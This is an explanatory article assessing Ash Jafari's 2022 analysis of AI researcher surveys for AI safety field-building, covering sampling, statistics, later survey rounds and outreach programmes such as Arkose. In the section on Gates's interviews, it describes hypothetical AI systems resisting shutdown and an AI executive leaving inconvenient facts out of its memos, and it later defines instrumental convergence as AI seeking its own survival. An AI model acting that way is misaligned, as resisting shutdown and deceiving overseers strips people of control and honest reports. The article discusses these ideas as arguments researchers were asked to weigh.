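# Ash Jafari's 2022 analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building

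## What did the post set out to do, and whom did its surveys ask?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of AI systems, especially severe risks from advanced ones. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Field-building brings people into a research field and supports them there, for instance through courses, fellowships, career advice and outreach. Field-builders in AI safety have to decide whom to approach and what to offer them, and in 2022 they had only a few surveys to base those decisions on.

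On 5 December 2022, Ash Jafari brought some of that evidence together in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its stated aim was to help "grow the pipeline of AI safety researchers", meaning the route from first interest in the subject to a career in it. Jafari wanted to know how researchers' backgrounds, such as years of experience or earlier exposure to arguments about AI, affect their response to AI safety, and what keeps interested people from entering the field. The post relies on existing sources rather than a new survey: one public dataset, two more that their owners supplied on request, and the published impressions of two people who had talked to researchers at length.

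### The AI Safety Field-Building Hub

Jafari did the work as part of the AI Safety Field-Building Hub, which Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, had started in July 2022. Gates provided comments and support. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), Gates pointed out that aspiring field-builders had no equivalent of the many programmes that offered aspiring safety researchers mentors, money and project ideas. The Hub would pay contractors to carry out single projects, mostly at $30 to $40 an hour and for two months at first.

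Most of those projects involved outreach to AI researchers working in universities and companies. Gates thought that alignment research was short of people at PhD level and above, and that such people change careers less readily than students. Gates also thought the AI research community as a whole would have to take safety arguments more seriously before many of them moved into alignment. Knowing which parts of the community already take these arguments seriously is useful for planning this outreach.

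One of the Hub's funders was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Gates stopped hiring when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates announced that the Hub was closing after six months and admitted to not having properly assessed its impact. The retrospective includes Jafari's post in its list of the Hub's write-ups and names Jafari as one of fifteen people who helped with data collection, copyediting and similar work.

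### The five sources

The largest source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading machine learning conferences. Jafari used the 2022 round, documented in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Two smaller surveys came from organisations that help people into the field. AI Safety Support ran the AISS survey among people interested in AI safety, and the AGISF survey came from AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

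The other two sources are sets of conversations. Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers before founding the Hub, and the project's website, *Interviews*, describes how they were chosen. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, had written about his own conversations in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022).

| Source | Who took part | When | Route to them | How many | Use in the post |
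|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 (AI Impacts) | Authors at the conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Email to a random share of the authors | 738 of about 4,271 (17%), some with partial answers | Which groups of researchers are most concerned |
| AISS survey | People interested in AI safety | Early 2021 | Open invitation, spread widely | No total in the post; 120 on its largest charted question | What academics and industry professionals lack |
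| AGISF survey | "A broad range of people", in Jafari's words | No date in the post | Announcement on LessWrong | 61 | Plans for after the course |
| Gates's interviews | 92 researchers with NeurIPS or ICML 2021 submissions, 5 on recommendation | February and March 2022 | Cold email, with payment | 97 | Awareness of alignment and views on it |
| Hobbhahn's conversations | Academics, mostly PhD students | Several years up to October 2022 | Chats, talks and posters | 100 to 200 | Advice on talking to researchers |

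ESPAI has the soundest design of the five. AI Impacts took every author from the two conferences, randomly assigned each to its own survey or another team's, and emailed everyone in its group whose address it could find, so nobody picked the invitees by hand. But about five in six did not answer, so the results may suffer from non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. If researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer a survey about its future, ESPAI overstates how worried researchers are. The response rate alone cannot show whether this happened.

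Gates's interviews have a worse version of the same weakness. The invitation email asked about perceptions of AI and its future without mentioning AI safety, which made it less likely that only people already interested in safety would reply. But Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, and thought this biased the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help, or earn the money. The five interviewees who were not chosen at random were generally senior people whose opinions on safety Gates thought especially useful. The other 92 came from the same two conferences, in the same year, as the ESPAI respondents, so agreement between the two sources is weak evidence about researchers who publish elsewhere.

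Hobbhahn's post records what he noticed over several years of trying to explain AI safety. He did no sampling and did not claim to. His count includes short chats, long discussions, group meetings, invited talks, and a poster that he and a colleague showed at two gatherings of European doctoral students, with about 150 and 200 participants. He spoke with only a handful of professors and warned readers not to rely on what he wrote about them.

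The post at first said, wrongly, that AI Safety Support (AISS) had surveyed people it had worked with before. Linda Linsefors, who worked at AISS when it ran the survey, replied in the comments that most respondents had had no earlier contact with the organisation, and that the team had spread the survey as widely as it could. Linsefors estimated from the timing of the responses that half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Jafari then updated the post. The correction makes the AISS answers more useful, because viewers of introductory videos are closer to the newcomers field-builders want to reach than an organisation's existing contacts would be.

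They are still people who had found the subject and cared enough to fill in a form about it, as are the AGISF respondents. This is the main limit of the post's design, because the two surveys can show what slows down people already on their way into AI safety but not what would attract a typical machine learning researcher, who may never have thought about it. Only ESPAI and most of Gates's interviews drew on researchers at large.

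ESPAI is also limited as a guide to field-building, because it recorded opinions about risk, and Jafari used no questions from it about whether respondents would work on safety. Jafari's summary nonetheless describes some groups as more sympathetic to alignment research, which is a doubtful inference from their opinions about risk. Gates found in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023) that the interviewees' interest in doing alignment research did not seem to track their agreement with the arguments for AI risk.

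### What ESPAI asked

Several ESPAI questions turn on high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. It exists, by the survey's definition, once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to leave aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether such machines are feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them. Jafari took four questions and turned each into a yes-or-no measure:

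- If HLMI exists at some point, how probable is an "extremely bad" long-run impact on humanity, such as extinction? Jafari counted answers of 5% or more.
- How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with the present? Jafari counted "more" and "much more".
- How probable is it that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? Again the threshold was 5%.
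- How probable is it that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" has that result? The threshold was the same.

Jafari's post words the HLMI question as if it asked directly for the probability of disaster. The original asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and people who have to fill in every box may well give the worst outcome a few points. The 5% threshold is also sensitive to small differences, because the median answer in AI Impacts' results was exactly 5% for both the HLMI question and extinction from AI advances, which puts the threshold in the most crowded part of the distribution. A respondent who moves from 4% to 5% changes the count, but a further increase, even to 60%, has no effect on it.

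The control question had a higher median, 10%, even though it describes a special case of extinction from AI advances, and a special case cannot be more probable than the general one. AI Impacts attributed this either to chance, since separate random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely because it is easier to picture. Both explanations are reasons not to read much into small differences between answers to the two questions.

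The survey's definition of AI safety research covered any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems. Its examples included long-term existential risk, making algorithms easier to interpret, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so respondents who wanted more safety research did not necessarily want more alignment research.

### How the post compared groups

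The method was simple. Jafari divided the ESPAI respondents by sector, AI subfield, length of career, thought given to HLMI, thought given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the continent of their undergraduate university. For each group a chart gives the percentage that passed the threshold, with error bars of one standard error. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one random sample to another, and for a proportion *p* in a group of *n* people it is

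√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a proportion of one half in a group of 30 people, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. For the difference between two groups of that size, it is about 13 points, so the difference would have to be about 25 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 people in each group, 14 points would be enough. The groups behind the charts are much smaller than the total of 738 suggests, because each ESPAI respondent received only a random selection of the questions.

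Jafari several times calls a difference significant but reports no statistical test. The analysis divides the sample in six ways and compares answers to up to four questions for each, so a few differences would look striking by chance. Jafari also did not use regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. If researchers who studied in North America had also thought more about HLMI, for example, both traits would appear linked to concern, and the charts could not separate their effects.

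Jafari included every question with 30 or more responses. That minimum must have applied to a question's total responses rather than to each group of respondents, since one chart of the AISS answers compares 38 industry professionals with 27 academics. Only a very large difference between groups that small is meaningful.

The post acknowledges many of these limitations. It describes the findings as "directional" and a starting point, and states that the studies were not randomised controlled trials and had not been rigorously analysed. It also notes that new programmes had started since the AISS survey of early 2021, and that the line between academia and industry can be blurry. The labels for AI subfields were rough because Gates, who was not an expert in those subfields, had assigned them by hand very quickly. These caveats are fair, though the one about randomised trials is somewhat irrelevant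 because opinion surveys are not randomised trials. The post's limitations section does not mention non-response or the prior interest of the AISS and AGISF respondents, which are more serious problems for a reader who wants to act on the results.

### Reception and later use

The post attracted little attention, with a vote score of 30 on the EA Forum and 11 on LessWrong, compared with 126 and 49 for the announcement of the Hub. One commenter was puzzled that Jafari's post had received downvotes and asked for an explanation. The commenter also offered to share more data privately, including a survey of 70 people about the arguments that had persuaded them of AI risk, another on the difficulties people in the field face, and records of attitudes before and after research events called Alignment Jams. The two then discussed the data privately, but the comments do not record the outcome.

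Gates made the clearest later use of the analysis. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, which also exists as a Google document (dated 2/1/2022, evidently a mistake for 2023), examines whether anything about a researcher predicts how a conversation on alignment will go. Gates worked mainly from the 97 interviews and included Jafari's ESPAI charts alongside them for subfield, career stage, sector and previous thought about AI. Gates had not independently verified Jafari's results, and interpreted the chart of academics and industry researchers differently from Jafari's summary. Gates also added the post to a running list of field-building work to track. Little other use of the analysis is known, and none by anyone outside the Hub.

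## Which researchers did the post find most concerned, and did later surveys agree?

Jafari mainly concluded from ESPAI that some groups of researchers worry about AI much more than others. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, researchers with five years' experience or less rated the risks of HLMI higher than more senior researchers did. Researchers who had thought more about HLMI, or about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, were more worried and more often wanted society to prioritise safety research. Those with undergraduate degrees from North America thought a bad outcome from HLMI was more likely than those who had studied in Europe or Asia did. Academics were more concerned than industry researchers about extinction, but less concerned about humans losing control of AI.

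Taken at face value, these findings suggest that field-builders should start with young academics in North America. Whether that is good advice depends on how many people each comparison included and whether AI Impacts found the same differences when it ran the survey again.

### How many people answered each question

Far fewer than 738 people answered some of the questions Jafari charted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, lists the counts. Its first author, Katja Grace, leads AI Impacts.

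| Question | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that HLMI's long-run impact is extremely bad | 559 | 2,704 | 5% |
| Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 1,321 | 5% |
| Probability of the same from human inability to control AI | 162 | 661 | 10% |
| Priority that society should give AI safety research | 263 | 1,329 | "More" |

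AI Impacts asked everyone the HLMI question, but the 149 and the 162 belong to separate random subsets. Chance differences between these two small samples, each divided between sectors, could easily have produced the odd result about academia and industry. The two halves of that result would also be consistent if academics had other routes to extinction in mind, such as engineered viruses, but chance seems the likelier explanation.

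### What a difference in samples this small can show

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the 149 people who answered the general extinction question were 110 academics and 39 industry researchers, and that 55% of the academics and 45% of the industry researchers gave a probability of 5% or more. (All four numbers are invented, apart from the total.) The standard error of the difference is

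√(0.55 × 0.45 / 110 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, 18 points. A measured gap of 10 points would therefore be compatible with academics being 28 points more concerned than industry researchers, or 8 points less. If the 1,321 people who answered in 2023 split in the same ratio, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, and the same gap would be good evidence of a real difference.

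Small samples also exaggerate the differences they reveal. If the true gap were 10 points, an analyst with 149 answers would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the right direction. To be significant, the measured gap would have to be at least 18 points, nearly double the true one.

The error bars in Jafari's charts show one standard error, so two bars can fail to overlap without the difference being significant, though readers often assume otherwise. When the bars of two equally large groups just touch, the estimates are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either group, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce one at least that big about 16% of the time. For significance at the 5% level, the estimates have to be nearly 2.8 standard errors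 apart, which leaves a clear space between the bars.

Jafari also made about 24 comparisons (six splits on four questions), or more if you count every pair of continents or career stages. If none of the groups really differed, about one of the 24 would still pass a test at the 5% level (24 × 0.05 = 1.2), and nearly four would pass the looser test of non-overlapping error bars. The post reports about eight differences, more than you would usually see if no groups differed, but two or three of them could well be due to chance.

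The 2023 answers suggest how much the share of "concerned" researchers depends on the 5% cut-off. That year, 58% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. About one in five therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%, since people like round numbers. If the same analysis had counted only answers above 5%, the share could have dropped by almost 20 points.

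### The later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with nearly identical questions, but invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. It offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working email addresses. The 2022 and 2023 results still seem comparable, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample, and Grace and colleagues found that these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

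Another round followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announced the results, summarizes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents in 2023. The 2023 results are a better test of Jafari's findings because they come from a larger sample and include a breakdown by group, which the 2024 announcement lacks.

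### Experience

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) allows a direct test of Jafari's finding on length of career, using the same question and 5% threshold. It reports the share of researchers in each career-length group who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

| Group in ESPAI 2023 | Share giving 5% or more |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
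| In current field 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| In current field 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| In current field 20 years or more | 48.0% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |

AI Impacts concluded that seniority had little effect on these opinions. That is fair when seniority is measured by citations or PhD date, but the figures fall steadily with time in the field, in the direction Jafari reported. The groups also overlap, because the group with five or more years in a field includes everyone with 20, and this hides part of the difference. For example, if half of the participants had been in their field for five years or more, the figure for the other half would be about 61%, some 7 points higher.

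Jafari was probably right about newcomers, but the effect is modest. With the 559 answers from 2022, a true gap of 7 points would produce a statistically significant result less than half the time. Professional standing showed a different pattern from time in the field, since researchers with at least 100 citations were more concerned than participants as a whole. Nearly half of the people with 20 years in their field still passed the threshold, so a field-builder who wants experienced researchers has little reason to be put off by their age.

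Jafari's post cites Marius Hobbhahn's conversations as support for the finding on experience. They add little, since Hobbhahn had talked to very few professors.

### Previous thought about AI

Grace and colleagues report the same link between concern and previous thought in their 2023 survey, where participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. The survey measured previous thought about the social impacts of superhuman AI on a five-step scale. Grace later described the answers of people on the top two steps as similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher, so the difference may be small.

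Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents were at the top of that scale, calling the social impacts a particular interest of theirs. If the proportion was the same in 2022, about 15 of the 149 people who answered the general extinction question belonged to this group, and a percentage calculated from 15 people has a standard error of up to 13 points.

Cause and effect are harder to establish. Thinking about advanced AI may lead people to see it as dangerous, in which case a field-builder could change minds by giving researchers time and material to think. But people who already find AI alarming have more reason to think about it, and worried friends or colleagues could encourage both the thinking and the concern. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Following the same people over time would help, and in 2022 AI Impacts did contact participants from earlier surveys again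 to compare their answers. It would be even better to run an experiment that introduces some researchers, chosen at random, to the arguments and later asks everyone the same questions.

Even so, the finding is useful for choosing whom to invite to a workshop for people who already take AI risk seriously. Whatever explains the link, organizers can expect to find more such people among those who have thought about the subject.

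### Place of study

Jafari found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia were less worried than North Americans, but the 2023 survey did not support this. In that survey, the group from Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than the sample as a whole, as Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (October 2025). The comparison is inexact because Jafari's finding concerned the question about HLMI's overall impact rather than extinction, but a field-builder would need the pattern to hold across such similar questions.

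In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly earlier than those with degrees from North America. Jafari's result on risk came from a single round and has not been shown to hold across rounds, so it is not a good reason to favour North American universities in outreach.

### Academia and industry

Later surveys have not supported either half of the sector finding. Grace reports that academics and industry researchers both had median estimates of extinction risk of at least 5% in 2023. This makes a large split between the sectors less likely, but it doesn't prove that they agree, because two groups with similar medians can still differ in how many of their members are very worried.

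Jafari also found that industry researchers expected HLMI somewhat sooner. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found a loosely similar pattern in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than the researchers at frontier labs. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were few and chosen for their prominence, so these results are weak evidence about the views of the ordinary conference authors in ESPAI.

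### Support for safety research

The change over time is much clearer than most of the differences between groups. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. That rose to 69% in 2022 (68% in the journal article) and 70% in 2023. The share who chose "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but a rise of about 20 points is about four standard errors, well beyond what chance would explain. The further rise in 2023 is too small to be meaningful.

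Nearly all of this shift came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the 2023 public letters on AI risk. So when Jafari's post appeared, field-builders were addressing a community in which most people already supported more safety work, at least as the survey broadly defined it.

Support for alignment in particular was more qualified. ESPAI also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable AI system may pursue exactly the goal it has been given, with results nobody wanted. Jafari did not use the questions about this argument, although they come closer to measuring sympathy for alignment research than the extinction questions do. In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems,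 and 40% thought it less valuable. In 2023, 31% thought it more valuable and 30% less valuable. This was a more favourable balance, but still far from a consensus that more people should switch to alignment.

In 2023, 55% of the researchers surveyed also attributed concerns about AI's future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The dangers that troubled them most were false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, and large-scale manipulation of public opinion, at 79%. Alignment researchers usually emphasise other dangers.

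Researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided on the speed of AI development: 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to measure any change in opinion.

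### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics of ESPAI suspect that non-response bias inflates its risk figures. Bias could also lower those figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Grace's October 2025 reply begins with recruitment. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit out of irritation at the questions about catastrophe.

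Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they care about AI risk, yet their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that the headline figure isn't produced by committed activists. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that researchers who consider such speculation silly don't take the survey, since they too may have thought little about the subject. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions but doubts that there are many. She has little direct evidence for this. Of a dozen people who explained in 2024 why they had not taken part, two mentioned such motives.

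The reply is also stronger for 2023 than for the data Jafari used. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, and 179 of the 738 gave no answer on HLMI's impact. In the worst case, where all 179 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 48% to about 36%. That would still be a substantial minority, but the possible error is much larger than in 2023.

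Other surveys suggest that the level of concern depends on who is asked and how. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences as in 2022, which found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The same team found that college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Grace doubts that this effect would carry over to researchers used to working with numbers, but even a modest shift would move many people below Jafari's 5% threshold.

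Non-response can bias comparisons between groups if it distorts some groups' results more than others'. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, women 66% and people who had studied in Asia 84%. If the senior researchers who replied were unusually interested in the future of AI, and therefore unusually worried, the true gap between newcomers and veterans would be wider than the one measured. Grace proposes offering some invitees much more than $50 to see whether the extra people who respond hold different views.

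## How did the post say researchers should be approached, and what has been learned since?

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also recommends that people talking to researchers explain the case for AI safety rather than try to convince them of it, welcome questions and criticism, and share existing research papers. Jafari took this advice from Marius Hobbhahn's account of his conversations, *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, not from the survey data.

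Hobbhahn first tried to persuade academics that AI safety mattered and that they should consider working on it. Most of those conversations felt like failures, because hardly anyone changes career after one discussion. He was also less willing to engage with objections when he was trying to persuade people. Explaining why some people work on the problem went better. He advised patience even with weak objections, since many people he met were new to the subject. He recommended papers because PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but would take a preprint seriously even without peer review.

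Jafari left out what may be Hobbhahn's most practical advice, to suggest safety topics close to a researcher's own work. Hobbhahn proposed research on reward design to people in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. He proposed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to people who work on those networks. He also advised against opening with human extinction. Most of the academics he met found deliberate misuse of AI, such as state surveillance, more plausible than harm nobody intended.

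Hobbhahn's account is useful for identifying common misunderstandings (some academics thought AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars). It can't show that explaining works better than persuading, because he never tried both approaches on similar people at the same time. He changed his approach over several years, while he also gained practice and academic standing and AI systems became more impressive. He mentions all of these as possible reasons his conversations improved. Even then, academics who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. In a later comment, mostly about lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, he guessed that fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed their actions.

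Jafari's dislike of hard persuasion has some outside support. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' distrust of the alignment community to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion.

### What Gates's interviews found

Vael Gates's 97 interviews are more systematic, since Gates put much the same arguments to everyone and later asked whether the conversation had made a difference. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, Gates asked when, if ever, the participant expected AI that could replace all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down, because a system that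 is switched off cannot reach its goal. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and so leaves inconvenient facts out of its memos.

For each argument, 55 of the 97 participants said at some point that it was valid. This count is generous because it includes people who also raised objections.

Gates (2022) told a Stanford audience in June that 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and about 39% had heard of AI alignment, though they could not necessarily define it. Jafari repeats the 39% figure in the post and describes it as a great surprise. In the final analysis, the figure was 41%.

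Of the 55 people who gave an answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others had different priorities or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, so interest among all 97 was probably lower than 13 out of 55.

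Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 (95%) replied, which suggests that few resented the conversation. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The 51% does not measure persuasion, though, because Gates didn't ask in which direction beliefs had moved, and the figure could include people who came away less worried. Participants who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect less often than the rest (45% against about 60%). Participants were also answering the person who had interviewed and paid them, which may have led some to say yes out of politeness. In the spring of 2022, AI companies also announced striking new models, such as DALL-E 2 and PaLM, that could have changed people's minds without any interview. To separate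 that effect from the effect of the interviews, Gates would have needed a comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed.

The reports of new actions are also hard to interpret. All 12 people who reported new actions had either said no to alignment work or given no answer, and none of the 13 who had expressed interest in it reported any. With numbers this small, that could be chance, but it gives field-builders no reason to treat stated interest as a sign that someone will act.

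### Could anything predict a researcher's interest?

In Gates's follow-up analysis, interest in alignment work was not clearly linked to age or citation record, and academics seemed only slightly more interested than industry researchers. Among people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who rejected the argument.

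Agreement with the arguments varied more. Researchers at higher-ranked universities accepted both arguments more often, as did those with a higher h-index, a measure of publications and citations. This goes against Hobbhahn's tentative impression that senior academics tend to dismiss the subject. People in reinforcement learning and statistical inference seemed more sympathetic than those in computer vision. Gates planned to approach more researchers in the first two fields but called the data comparing fields chaotic and mostly untrustworthy.

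The same caution should apply to the rest of the correlations. The main table tests 31 characteristics of the researchers against 12 outcomes, for a total of 372 tests. About 19 would fall below the 5% threshold by chance alone, and only 17 did. The strongest link was between university rank and accepting both arguments (a correlation of 0.37, with a p-value of 0.002), but chance alone would produce roughly as strong a result somewhere in 372 tests. The interviews are therefore a poor basis for choosing whom to approach.

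Gates thought that the way the conversation is conducted matters a good deal. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which contains 11 of the interviews, Gates argued that established researchers have more settled views than students and need a real dialogue to change their minds. Gates also thought that friendliness, knowledge of AI and a Stanford position had helped. If so, someone else using the same script might get different results.

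### Which readings do researchers find convincing?

Hobbhahn's advice to send papers leaves open which texts work best. In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot in which 28 machine learning researchers rated introductory readings on AI safety. A series of posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt received the highest ratings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) summarises the pilot as finding that researchers preferred texts for a machine learning audience, which were usually by machine learning researchers and more technical than philosophical.

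One objection is that the respondents may have preferred texts that avoid the central concern, that people could lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, because they would dispute it. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post similarly worried that people who never hear about extinction may go on misunderstanding what AI safety is about. Hobbhahn replied that he had only advised against starting with extinction, and that many of his conversations reached the subject after half an hour.

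Field ran a stronger test by assigning readings at random and asking respondents about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk, was the control. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing of the warnings, but Field found no significant effect of any reading on their beliefs.

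Field takes this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews, but the small sample explains it at least as well. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text. If you compared only their final answers, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be significant, and a few minutes of reading would rarely have so large an effect. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a small shift.

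### Arkose

Gates went on to found Arkose, a nonprofit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals, and later handed it to Victoria Brook. On the calls, staff introduced people to catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to their expertise, and discussed jobs and funding. This was close to what Hobbhahn had recommended.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke with 311 people, usually once and for 37 minutes on average. It reported that 78% of the 52% who filled in the feedback form said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. They answered immediately after the call, when they could report little more than an intention. Staff invited 200 to 500 professionals a week by email, and 2.3% responded.

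In its funding appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000, on top of the money it still had, to continue for a year and hold another 300 to 800 calls. That is $250 to $670 in new funding per call. Arkose said that getting a senior researcher involved one to three months sooner would be a great outcome. A second survey, six months after the calls, recorded a variety of concrete actions, but Arkose kept part of its impact analysis private and did not publicise individual successes, to protect participants' privacy.

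Several funders said that Arkose was close to meeting their standard, but none gave enough, and it closed in 2025. Arkose received little explanation and could only guess that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. The closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked. The published results show that some senior researchers welcome such calls, but not how many would have become involved anyway.

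### Awareness and concern since 2022

Field also asked respondents how well they knew the ideas behind AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. About 60% of the people Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment. The samples differ, but awareness had probably grown.

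More specialised ideas were still unfamiliar. For instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, 63% knew at most the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.)

The respondents least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Field calls the link strong in the conclusion, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

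Selection could explain much of this. About one in eleven respondents was a safety researcher, and Field had recruited most of them through a safety fellowship. They knew the terms, and their average answer on whether people overstate the risks was about 1.4 standard deviations below that of the academics. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, those differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Respondents may also have become worried before they learned the terms, just as concern may have come before thought in ESPAI's results. Only the study's reading test could have separated cause from selection, and it was too small.

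Existential risk is rarely the first worry that comes to researchers' minds. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, which fits what Hobbhahn had heard in his conversations.

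This is compatible with ESPAI's median of 5% for human extinction or severe disempowerment. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, but thinks AI will almost certainly spread misinformation, can reasonably name misinformation as the greater worry. If everyone reasoned this way, the median would still be 5% and nobody would name existential risk. Still, extinction would be so much worse than misinformation that someone who fully believed in a 5% chance of it might be expected to put it first. Perhaps many researchers do not weigh their worries by severity, or perhaps the 5% is a rough number they gave because they were asked for one. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

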